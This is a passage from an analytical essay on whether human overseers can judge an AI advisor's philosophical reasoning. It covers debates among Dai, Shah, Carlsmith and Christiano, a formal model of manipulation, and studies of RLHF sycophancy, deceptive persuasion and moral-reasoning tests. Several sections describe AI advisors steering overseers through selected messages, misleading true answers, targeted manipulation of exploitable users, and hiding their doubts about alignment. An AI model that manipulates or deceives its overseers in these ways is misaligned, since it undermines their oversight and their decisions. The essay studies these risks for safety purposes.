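Shah pointed out that this could mean two things. If metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, that is true whether or not people work on it now, so it gives them no reason to start. If the claim is instead that AI won't be able to help because people haven't tried, Shah could see no argument for it. This is a good objection to what Dai had said, but it may also be that AI can help and that people who have made no progress themselves can't tell whether it has. Early work could then be worthwhile even if it solved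 nothing, because it would make the overseers better judges of the AI's work.

Shah and Dai disagreed about whether a corrigible AI could help with hard philosophy at all. Shah argued that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in technology. Shah also argued that AI has plenty of philosophical writing to learn from, but described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai guessed that there is at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophical writing, with experiments to back it up. Companies may also neglect philosophical ability because customers will pay more for technical ability.

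Shah and Dai each made concessions. Shah agreed that copying philosophers by machine learning would not work, and that the lack of ground truth matters if people apply machine learning to philosophy directly. Shah thought it matters less if AI contributes through a more indirect method built on human reasoning, because technology may need such methods too. Shah remained optimistic but removed the statement of optimism from the newsletter for lack of good arguments. Dai conceded that humans developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, so AI might develop it for the same reasons and things might turn out well without any theory. Dai thought it risky to rely on this, and Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position. Dai also thought it reasonable to say that AI makes the problem more urgent but is not its main source, and did not object to people working on corrigibility.

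The thread ends without a direct answer to how anyone would know that an AI was helping. Shah had good reasons to expect that AI *could* help, but those reasons don't give the overseers a way to check whether it is helping.

### Would people lose an ability they already have?

Dai had cited Alex Zhu's related worry that an AI which knows its own philosophical limits may still be unable to improve itself safely. Zhu also compared a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers. The followers might live very well and still waste most of the future's potential value, because they never thought hard enough about what to ask for.

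A reader asked why people with AI assistants would be in a worse position than people today. If people are competent enough at metaphilosophy to make progress now, why would they lose that competence once they had powerful assistants? They would also have had much more time to think, and might be more intelligent. The reader added that the same story could be told about a civilisation that never built AI and gradually discovered other technologies.

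Zhu answered that it depends on who "people" are. Good ideas now spread because some powerful people listen to reasonable ones, and others then copy the powerful. If AI makes one group far more powerful than the rest, that group may have no need to listen, and its competence may already be low or may suffer from the AI's influence. Zhu conceded that limiting the AI's power would make manipulation much less likely, and agreed that one ideology controlling the world could do similar harm without AI.

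The reader's question is a fair challenge to pessimists, who should be able to say what would be lost. The overseers of the data centre would most likely lose contact with critics who do not share their advisor. The reply is less useful against Dai's numbered argument, because it depends on the assistants leaving people's competence intact. The overseers would have to use that same competence to judge whether it was intact.

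### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, partly because the paper sets a different target. By "human-like" philosophy, Carlsmith means the kind humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is correct in some absolute sense. AIs will need it to extend human concepts to cases unlike any in their training, as the overseers must extend "suffering" to software. Philosophers often do this by seeking reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together.

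Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept. For example, people who start with the same values might refine them differently and end up disagreeing about whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Perhaps no way of refining them is objectively right. People may still care that the question is settled by *their* method, although they couldn't say exactly what it is.

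With this target, developers need to know what people would endorse after reflection, rather than what makes philosophy reach the truth. That seems more like an ordinary fact about people, but the overseers can't look it up either, and there may be no single fact to find if people's reflection could end in several places.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy well from its disposition to do so when it matters. Carlsmith expects the capability to arrive eventually without special effort, since a superintelligence will know better than humans do how humans would extend their ethics to a new case. But it might arrive too late to help with earlier work on AI safety, which is a reason to invest in it sooner. The disposition is the harder part, because an advisor could know that the overseers would end up caring about digital minds that never report distress, and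 still write an excellent case for ignoring them.

Carlsmith thinks philosophy is mostly another instance of a general problem, that of getting a capable AI to do good work that people struggle to evaluate. Philosophy may be an unusually hard instance for two reasons. First, an AI may be less likely to learn it from training in other subjects. Alien species would probably converge on similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, so an AI may pick up the right way from its other training. Human ways of doing ethics may be more accidental, and if so, that training is less likely to produce them. Second, feedback is scarcer. Forecasters can't yet check a prediction about the next decade, but they can practise on shorter-term predictions that they can check. In ethics nobody ever gets that kind of feedback, because people can observe where opinion settles but not whether that opinion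 is correct.

The research Carlsmith proposes starts with examples of excellent human philosophy, preferably of people extending a principle to a live case, because most academic papers do something more theoretical. Developers would also train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, calibrated forecasting and a literary sensitivity to language. The best human judges would assess reasoning they could not have produced themselves. To go beyond what those judges can assess, developers would use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers would let AIs reflect on their own ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting, to see what views they end up with. They would also develop tools for inspecting how an AI reaches its conclusions, and use AI to help with all of this work.

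Carlsmith doesn't think that people must solve philosophy, or even metaphilosophy, before they build advanced AI. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether a remark was dishonest. The mistakes to fear are those that put civilisation permanently on the wrong path, and his main example is manipulation. For many other questions, he suggests first building AIs that don't go rogue, which takes little philosophical sophistication, and then using them to work on the answers. This is close to Shah's proposal that overseers and AI should tackle metaphilosophy together.

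### Dai's five objections

Dai welcomed the essay but thought that it understated the difficulties. Dai's comment under Carlsmith's essay lists five, and describes them as closely related:

1. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and nothing finally trustworthy stands behind it. Existing methods may not overcome this. If AIs then surpass humans in most areas while their philosophy lags or is distorted, it may be too late to stop.
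2. Human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman AI is optimising to score well on them.
3. Scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far, at least in public reports, and philosophy seems to pose special difficulties for it.
4. An AI may look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.
5. Philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. Developers seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise, and none of these is attractive.

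Dai later softened the first objection slightly, granting that people might still pause if the AIs themselves recognised that they were bad at philosophy and understood what followed from it. Dai expects AIs to lack this kind of strategic understanding by default, but thinks it may be easier to supply than philosophical competence.

The worry about optimising for human evaluations is the most serious objection to Carlsmith's plan, because nearly every item depends at some point on someone judging that a piece of philosophy is good. The tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning depend less on such judgements, but someone still has to decide whether the reasoning they reveal is sound. The complaint about scalable oversight is weaker, because it concerns only the methods' record so far, which could improve.

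The point about disagreement applies even if everything else works. Carlsmith anticipated part of it, comparing "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to. A dozen overseers might settle that question for themselves by choosing an advisor from their own tradition, but their decision would also affect a billion digital minds and everyone who needs the medical research, most of whom never chose that tradition. Another reader warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject it as a method. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically use it.

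### The conflict between alignment and competence

Dai later came to suspect that training an AI to be aligned with humans could itself make the AI worse at philosophy. The argument begins with metaethics, the study of what values are and whether moral claims can be true. No position in metaethics has won general agreement, so a competent reasoner should be unsure which is right. Several plausible positions imply that an AI might be wrong to serve human wishes. If moral realism is true, an AI should perhaps do what is objectively right even when humans want something else. If an agent's real values are those it would reach on reflection, the AI's real values may differ from any human's. An AI that takes such positions seriously can't be certain that it ought to be aligned with humans.

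Training that rewards complete commitment to human wishes would therefore tend to penalise this line of thought. Dai describes several possible results. The AI might adopt a strong anti-realism, on which there are no moral facts for its obedience to violate. It might say it is uncertain about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, which would distort its reasoning about AI values in general. Or it might conclude that certainty is a mistake and hide that conclusion. Corrigibility raises a similar difficulty, since an AI wiser than its overseers will sometimes have to accept corrections that it has good reason to think are wrong.

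In the data centre case, the overseers want to know whether artificial minds matter for their own sake, and their advisor is an artificial mind trained by its developers to serve people. If that training also taught it to avoid any thought that might weaken its commitment to serving people, it would probably mishandle some of the strongest arguments for the digital minds. The overseers might not notice, because its summary could still seem fluent and balanced.

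The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives. Dai thinks this is true of current designs and will remain so for the foreseeable future, but was unsure how much weight to give the argument as a whole. The argument also has a gap, because an AI can doubt that deference is right and still defer, much as a judge may apply a law while doubting that it is just. Training that rewarded deferential behaviour without discouraging doubts about it would put less pressure on philosophical reasoning than training that rewarded certainty. Nobody knows how cleanly developers can separate the behaviour from the doubts.

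One reader replied that a single AI might not need to do everything. Some systems could do philosophical research without seeing themselves as agents to whom the results apply. Others could use that research to plan and act for human institutions, and simple instruction-following tools could do the rest. The reader wasn't sure whether the conflict would persist. Part of it probably would, because the systems that act on the research have to understand it, and it may include reasons to disobey instructions. But a research system that takes no actions could follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion without becoming disobedient. Splitting the functions would not help the overseers judge whether the research was any good.

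### If people judge philosophy better than they write it

The numbered argument's weakest premise is the third, which allows only two ways to assess a reasoner. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, describes another in a guest post for Forethought. He says people are generally better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. Adelstein uses this gap in a plan for training successive generations of AI philosophers. He also reports Carl Shulman's plan to choose methods of reasoning by their success on questions with checkable answers.

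If Adelstein is right about the gap, Dai's third premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows, because the overseers could assess an advisor without checking its answers against the world or having a theory of its method. The first premise still stands, because having good judges does not give philosophy a ground truth. The second also stands, because people can recognise good philosophy without being able to say what makes it good, just as native speakers recognise a badly formed sentence without knowing the rule it breaks. To restore the conclusion, Dai would have to argue that recognition is unreliable in the cases that matter.

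Adelstein mentions that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might be equally good philosophers. If so, judges who rewarded skill would have no way to choose between their conclusions. He also accepts that the gap might close at some level of competence, though he would be surprised if it closed abruptly. In a Forethought interview with Adelstein, the host Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs evaluating one another in succession would work as well as the plan requires. They also discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy.

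The gap may be wider for bad philosophy than for good. Suppose somebody defines knowledge as justified true belief. A critic describes a woman who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't seem to know it, and most people can see the problem within a minute. It is much harder to confirm that a definition has no such problem. An argument X holds up completely only if

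for every objection O₁ there is a reply R₁, such that for every further objection O₂ there is a reply R₂, and so on.

Chess, like philosophical argument, consists of moves and replies. When the board can be arbitrarily large, checking that a move is the best one is about as hard, in the worst case, as finding it. Philosophers can learn something useful without considering every possible objection, and an argument that has survived many good critics deserves more trust than an untested one. But if overseers recognise good philosophy by looking for objections, they can rely on their judgement more when they reject an advisor's argument than when they accept one.

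Human judges also learned to recognise good philosophy by reading other humans, few of whom could predict exactly what would impress the judges. Dai objects that an AI capable of superhuman optimisation may learn to produce whatever the judges approve of, and that their judgement may fail on arguments selected to win their approval. Parfit's readers are therefore limited evidence of how well the overseers would judge an AI's philosophy.

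Even if the overseers could reliably recognise philosophical competence, this would mostly help them judge the quality of the work in front of them. They could judge pages A, B and C correctly and still reach a conclusion determined by the order in which they read them.

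## A formal model of advice, selection and manipulation

Overseers who can't check an advisor's philosophy might still be able to detect its influence on them. If they could tell when a message was pushing them towards a conclusion, they could correct for that influence without first settling whether the conclusion was right. In an exchange of comments with Dai, Christiano sketched a small model of how this might work.

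Dai described an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano, for years if necessary, until he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. This would look like an ordinary conversation about what is right, and any false claims in it would be philosophical ones that neither Christiano nor his own AI could recognise as false. Christiano thought recognising such a message takes about as much sophistication as producing it. If the attacker generates many messages and sends the one it predicts is most likely to work, a defending AI of equal ability can make the same prediction.

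The model has four parts:

- **X** is the judgement that people would reach through idealised deliberation.
- **X′** is the judgement they actually reach.
- **X″** is their AI's best estimate of X after it sees X′.
- **M** is a message that an attacker sends to shift X′, hoping to shift X″ as well.

In the data centre, X might be the weight the overseers would give a digital mind after ideal reflection, and X′ the weight they vote for.

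### Why the attacker can't predict the direction

Christiano stated the result and called it easy to derive. The steps are these:

1. Let I stand for everything the attacker knows. The defending AI knows it too, so its best estimate of X before anyone reads M is the average of the values X might take given I, or E[X | I].
2. The attacker chooses M using only I, so the choice tells the AI nothing new about X.
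3. People read M and reach X′, and the AI updates its estimate to X″ = E[X | I, M, X′].
4. If we average over every X′ that people might have reached, a correct estimate after the update equals the estimate before it: E[X″ | I, M] = E[X | I].

M doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so whatever the attacker sends, the attacker's best prediction of X″ is the estimate the AI already had. If the attacker could foresee a rise, the AI could foresee it too and would already have raised its estimate.

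For example, suppose the AI assigns a 50% probability to ideal reflection granting digital minds moral weight, and overseers left alone reach the ideal verdict 80% of the time, whichever it is. A vote for moral weight then raises the AI's estimate to 80%. Now suppose an attacker sends a message that makes the overseers vote for moral weight 95% of the time if that is the ideal verdict and 80% of the time if it isn't, or 87.5% of the time overall. The AI accounts for the message's effect, so a vote for moral weight raises its estimate only to about 54%, while a vote against lowers it to 20%. Weighted by the probability of each vote, the AI's estimate still averages 50%.

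The attacker has made the overseers' vote much less useful as evidence, without steering the AI. Christiano also pointed out this effect. An attacker who can't control what the AI believes may therefore still be able to stop it from learning what the overseers would think.

The result also concerns only the average estimate, but a decision can depend on whether an estimate passes a threshold. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts at 50%. An investigation that revealed everything would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then raises the judge's belief to exactly 50%, enough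 to convict, and occurs 60% of the time. The judge's average belief is still 30%. Somebody who chose which tests to run on the digital minds could likewise make the overseers close the data centre more often without shifting their average belief.

### Where the assumptions fail

Christiano granted three complications. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberative process. A corrigible AI's deference to people is quite different from treating their judgement as evidence. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know more about X than the defender does.

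Deference causes the most trouble inside the shelter. The derivation protects X″, the AI's estimate, but the overseers make the decision, so X′ takes effect. In the example, a corrigible AI would carry out the vote the attacker engineered, while estimating a 54% chance that the vote was right. It could resist the attack by acting on its own estimate, but it would then overrule the people it is supposed to serve.

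The missing definition also matters, because the derivation needs a single, fixed X that M can't change. If ideal reflection could reach several different conclusions, or if reading M might be part of ideal reflection, the AI has nothing fixed to estimate.

The assumption of shared knowledge is also a strong one. Little (2023), in an overview of formal work on persuasion, restricts attention to targets who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Overseers don't know their advisor's strategy, and people don't reliably update by Bayes' rule. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, allow the two sides to start from different beliefs, which makes influence predictable even when everyone reasons perfectly. If an advisor gives an 80% chance that a test will find signs of distress and the overseers give 50%, the advisor can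 expect the test to move them towards attributing moral weight. The advisor needn't deceive anyone for this to happen, and if it is better informed, good advice would have the same effect. So a predictable shift doesn't by itself prove manipulation.

Christiano's attacker is an outsider, whereas in the shelter the system that sends the messages may also be the one that checks them. The advisor and defender then share all their knowledge, as the derivation requires, but this gives the overseers little protection. Suppose training has left the advisor 80% confident in moral weight when a fair reading of the arguments would support only 50%. Its messages will lean toward 80%, and when it checks whether the overseers are going astray, it will compare them with that same figure and find nothing wrong. A separate defender would help only if it didn't have the same bias, and two AIs that learned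 philosophy from the same texts might well share it.

A defender can also be too suspicious. Dai imagined a filter that models what an uncorrupted person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. It would flag someone who honestly changed their mind in an unexpected direction, and their own AI might warn them that speaking up could get them blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were wrong, people might never fix them together, because a proposal to change them would look like another attack. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than guess whether the speaker had been corrupted. But he agreed that for people trying to answer moral questions together, his proposal would closely resemble Dai's filter.

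### A hundred messages

Christiano suggested a simple version of the attack, in which the attacker samples a few things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever most raises the listener's estimate. Each message is natural, but the errors compound. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Let p be the probability the overseers assign to digital minds having moral weight, and measure it in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. Each natural message shifts the log-odds by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. A typical message therefore moves p from 50% to about 50.5% or 49.5%, a change too small to notice.

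Over 100 neutral messages, the shifts mostly cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so belief ends between 45% and 55% about two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose the advisor drafts ten messages each time and sends the most favourable one. The largest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the average shift is 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.031. These shifts add up instead of cancelling, so after 100 messages the log-odds are about 3.1, a belief of about 96%.

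| Messages | Belief after neutral messages, two times in three | Belief after best-of-ten messages | Distance from neutral average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% to 51% | 53% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 48% to 52% | 58% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 45% to 55% | 96% | 15.4 |

A defender who knows the neutral distribution can catch this early. By the tenth message, belief has reached only 58%, but the chance that neutral messages would move it that far is less than one in a million.

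Selection may even help people who expect it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest results from a large sample with the same number of random results. When the noise is normally distributed, the selected results are always more useful to a decision maker, although for some other distributions they are always less useful. In the illustration, the best of ten drafts varies less from one message to the next than a random draft, so an overseer who subtracted the expected boost would face less noise. But people may not manage this subtraction. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on a similar model, the people evaluating the evidence departed significantly from the theory, and the researchers who supplied the evidence always benefited from being able to manipulate the selection.

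The defender's success depends on knowing that honest messages would average zero. But if there are good reasons to give digital minds moral weight, honest messages might average 0.031 and also bring the overseers' belief to 96%. The defender sees the same total in either case and never sees the nine discarded drafts. Selected messages vary less than honest ones, but this helps the defender only if it knows how much honest messages vary. An advisor that settled for an average push of 0.02 could nearly match the variation of honest messages and would still bring belief to about 88%.

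Christiano restated Dai's worry in almost these terms. In his version, the defender can tell which of two messages favours a conclusion more, but can't tell whether the messages are suspiciously favourable or whether sound deliberation favours that conclusion. He thought this could happen only if the right answer depends on things that other people know but the listener and their AI don't, or if the AI has to defer to a process that involves other people. A dozen overseers deliberating together are such a process. If Dai is right that nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, nobody can say how far honest arguments should move the overseers.

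### Selection that nobody intended

The advisor in the illustration chooses messages for their effect on belief. Ordinary training can lead to similar selection without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the AI so that its answers score higher on the second model.

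Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this kind of selection does. If a system drafts N answers and returns the one with the highest score, the average of any feature g of its answers changes by exactly

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the probability that another random draft scores no higher, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If N is 10 and both g and the score are the shift in log-odds, the formula gives the 0.031 of the illustration.

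But the score can be something else, such as how much the overseers like the answer. Suppose their liking correlates at 0.3 with how far an answer favours moral weight, perhaps because such answers make them feel compassionate. If both are normally distributed, choosing the best-liked of ten drafts shifts belief by about 0.3 × 0.031 ≈ 0.009 each time. After 100 messages, belief averages about 72%, even though the system selected only for how much the overseers liked the answers.

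Shapira and colleagues derived a similar rule for training. Training can amplify a leaning only if the leaning comes from the scores, which the AI's developers learned from people's preferences. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that had it before training. There is therefore little to amplify in a system that almost always corrects bad arithmetic, and most in one that argues for moral weight half the time and against it half the time, so contested philosophical questions may be especially exposed. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' false beliefs, and in their experiments the unequal rewards were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

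Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human judges. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages and gave people three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In one version of the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the model became hardly any more accurate. It had learned to defend wrong answers partly by cherry-picking evidence, as the advisor does with its ten drafts, and partly by making evidence up. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted misbehaviour did no better than chance on this one. Overseers would have much longer than three minutes, but no answer key to show that their error rate had risen.

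Training can also teach an AI to mislead only the users who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on approval from simulated users. Some of these users treated the model as a therapist and rewarded it for encouraging their harmful impulses. Even when only 2% of users could be exploited this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Its written reasoning became distorted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded. When the researchers used other AIs to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

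Those users were language models, so the experiment can't show how often real people give feedback that an AI could exploit. It does show that an average over many users can hide harm to a few of them. An advisor with the same training might manipulate only the one overseer in twelve who is easiest to persuade, and the other eleven transcripts would look fine.

### Why Carlsmith treats manipulation as urgent

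Carlsmith would leave many philosophical questions until AIs can help with them. People need to address manipulation before then, because the AIs they use for philosophy and AI safety work will already be in a position to manipulate them.

He also thinks people plausibly care so much about whether they are being manipulated that systematic manipulation by AIs would be an existential catastrophe. Yet people don't understand well what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. A capable AI will also be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer, so human experience offers little guidance about how it should behave.

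The AI often can't resolve its doubts by asking. The situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time. Carlsmith's most troubling reason is that the way the AI describes the case can sway the answer, and the AI may be able to predict how. For example, the advisor might ask the overseers whether it may "leave out the weaker arguments" or "hide some of the arguments". If they would agree to the first and refuse the second, the advisor's choice of words determines whether it gets permission. It could show them both wordings, but it would still have to decide which differences in wording were worth showing.

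This undermines the suggestion that overseers should agree in advance on which kinds of influence they accept, at least if the advisor drafts the agreement. People could draft it themselves before they met the advisor, but they would then lack its knowledge of what to guard against. One reader of Carlsmith's essay called a world where this problem arises "absurdly dangerous". That may be a reason not to build such AIs yet, but people who have decided to consult one will still need to know what counts as manipulation.

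### Corrigible to whom?

If the overseers' wishes can change while the advisor talks to them, a corrigible advisor needs to know which wishes to follow. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagined an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photograph albums so that he can decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A fair selection would be better, but if the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet has to choose whether to follow the man as he is, as he was, or as he mistakenly remembers being.

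In the comments under Armstrong's post, Christiano chose the current user. He would object if an AI secretly set out to make him value something, however pleasant the conversation. He could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, and if it admitted to this, he would tell it to stop and it would. To carry on, the AI would have to lie, then lie again to keep its answers consistent, and further questions might expose the lies. Armstrong replied that true answers can mislead as well. For example, the valet could say that it was trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

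Dai's objection applies even if the AI is honest. Suppose an honest advisor tells its user that they should probably hold some moral view and offers to lay out the arguments for and against it. But the advisor overrates certain kinds of argument, and in trying to explain them clearly, it also makes them very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get an honest answer to each, and still end up with a wrong view.

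Dai argued that if the AI is corrigible to the original user, Christiano's basin of attraction doesn't exist, because once the AI has talked the user into a mistake, nothing pulls the AI back towards what the user used to believe. If it is corrigible to the current user, the basin exists, but the AI can move it. In the illustration, the overseers' wishes would move by 0.031 at a time. They might approve every message and end up 96% sure, with the advisor faithfully serving their new wishes.

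Christiano accepted that the values an AI is meant to serve will change. He said the aim is for the AI to change users' values only in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than with ordinary reflection. He didn't promise to eliminate moral error, and he expected a cautious AI to avoid irreversible commitments, as a cautious person would. Dai replied that small mistakes about how people want to change could compound. People may also have only a vague idea of how they want to change, in which case the AI's own habits would settle what they left open. Dai also doubted that caution about values would work well while other fields were advancing very fast. A protected reflection process without deadlines reduces this last problem, but not the problem of vague wishes.

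Christiano agreed that corrigibility leaves these problems open, but he ranked them well below making AI corrigible. He also suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties may have changed people's values more over the last few centuries than AI will, and in ways people never endorsed. Dai expected AI to have a greater effect than any other change in how people communicate, because most conversations between people would pass through it.

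Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the choice formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, people rate an AI's actions differently as their minds change, so the designer has to decide which ratings count. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates this at −100, but once converted, he rates further influence of the same kind at +100. An AI that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero. Christiano's AI should refuse the first step, because the current Bob doesn't want it. It is less clear whether it would refuse a conversion that took a hundred steps, each too small for Bob to mind.

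If the original Bob is a conspiracy theorist, however, an AI that follows his ratings will keep him one, even if he later wants to escape. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for the AI and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious permits only actions that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction. The researchers also found that the opposite verdict can seem right when the same numbers describe a different situation. If the AI were offering Bob an education that he dreads now and would later be grateful for, many people would want it to go ahead.

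## Tests of AI philosophical and moral reasoning

The overseers could test an advisor before consulting it. Researchers have built many tests of moral reasoning for AI, and a few of philosophical reasoning more broadly, but the results seem to conflict. On some tests, models rank above members of the public and even professional philosophers, while on others they miss things that most people notice. Much of the conflict comes from different standards for a good answer.

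### What a test would have to show

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have software check that each step follows from earlier ones. A mistaken proof fails this check even if it is persuasive. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to judge the argument.

The same software could check philosophical arguments, but it would settle much less. It would accept both arguments from the three pages about the data centre, one that some of the minds suffer and one that none of them do, and the overseers would still have to choose between the premises.

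Many test designers therefore compare an AI's verdicts with the ones most people give. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) criticises existing tests for concentrating on agreement with majority opinion. Other designers have judges rate the quality of the AI's arguments. Designers can measure truth only where somebody already knows the answer, which in philosophy mostly means questions of logic or fact. The overseers can assess how much protection a test offers by asking whether a persuasive advisor that is wrong about digital minds would get a lower mark than one that is right.

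Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, identify three obstacles to testing moral competence:

- **The facsimile problem.** A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. An advisor might repeat well-known arguments about pain and then fail on a case that no philosopher has written about.
- **Moral multidimensionality.** Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some moral and some not, and their relevance changes with the context. An advisor could reach a sensible verdict on the data centre by responding to the wrong detail, such as the cost of electricity.
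- **Moral pluralism.** People around the world hold different moral views, so an AI that serves all of them needs a new kind of standard.

They recommend adversarial tests as well as confirmatory ones. They care about competence, and not only about acceptable answers, because they consider proof of competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The passage is quoted by UAB, the university of one of the paper's writers. An advisor that has judged a hundred familiar cases correctly by imitation gives the overseers little reason to trust its advice about a billion digital minds.

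### Finding the features that matter

Most moral test questions make the morally relevant features easy to spot. They describe a short scenario, leave out everything irrelevant, and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that make clear what is at stake. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested five skills without this help: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgement, and recognising what further information would be useful.

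The researchers began with twelve scenarios from published datasets. Six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about them. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. The researchers kept the best human answer to each scenario, and another 590 people, recruited online, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each skill. The researchers converted these choices into a score β for each model, where the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills.

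For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve unpublished scenarios, removed the morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, which means judges would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public, though GPT-4o may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to rewrite the scenarios. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons for the features they had found and at drawing conclusions from them.

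This matters for the overseers because no one will have marked which facts about the data centre are morally relevant. An advisor might reason well about the reports of distress but overlook a line in the technical notes about engineers deleting and restarting any mind that stops working.

In the second experiment, the judges rated answers from nine professional moral philosophers no higher than the public's. Perhaps philosophers are no better than other people at everyday moral problems, the only kind the scenarios covered, or perhaps lay judges can't recognise the difference. The second possibility is worse, because overseers without philosophical training might also fail to tell a good advisor from a bad one. The test measures how good arguments seem to ordinary readers, so a persuasive advisor that was wrong would probably do well on it. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences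 in style may have influenced the judges.

### Telling good arguments from plausible ones

An advisor also has to turn a general value into a rule for the case at hand. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, built a test of this for AI systems that assist people's moral thinking and leave the decision to them. In their framework, the AI receives a description of a problem and a set of abstract values. It first works out what each value requires in the situation. For example, it might derive the rule "don't run a mind if you can't rule out that it is in distress" from the value of care. It then checks whether the consequences of each possible action satisfy or break the rule.

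Galatolo and colleagues used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to write the scenarios, rules and arguments. For each action, they generated one argument that the action satisfied the rule and another that it broke the rule, which gave them wrong arguments that sounded plausible. Judges from a pool of eight people, all at graduate level or above, marked the arguments, and then 18 openly available models marked them too.

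The best model agreed with the human judges on 71% of the arguments that applied a rule, where guessing would give about 50%. The best model agreed on 42% of the arguments that derived a rule from a value, but the scale for those had five options, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The models also wrote their own arguments, and a smaller AI trained on the human marks graded them. Gemma 3 12B passed 98% of the time when it applied rules and 80% when it derived them. Nearly all the models did worse at deriving rules. But the grader was right only 75% of the time when the researchers checked it against human-marked arguments, so Gemma's 98% pass rate doesn't show that 98% of its arguments were sound.

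A test that has models grade plausible but wrong arguments comes closer than most to what overseers need. A model that accepts anything fluent will do badly, and when the question is whether an action breaks a clear rule, the grade people give is often close to the truth. But the test's values come from an existing psychological theory, and models don't have to question them, so an advisor could pass easily and still be wrong about whether the value of care extends to software. Galatolo and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before answering.

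### Marking against a philosopher's list

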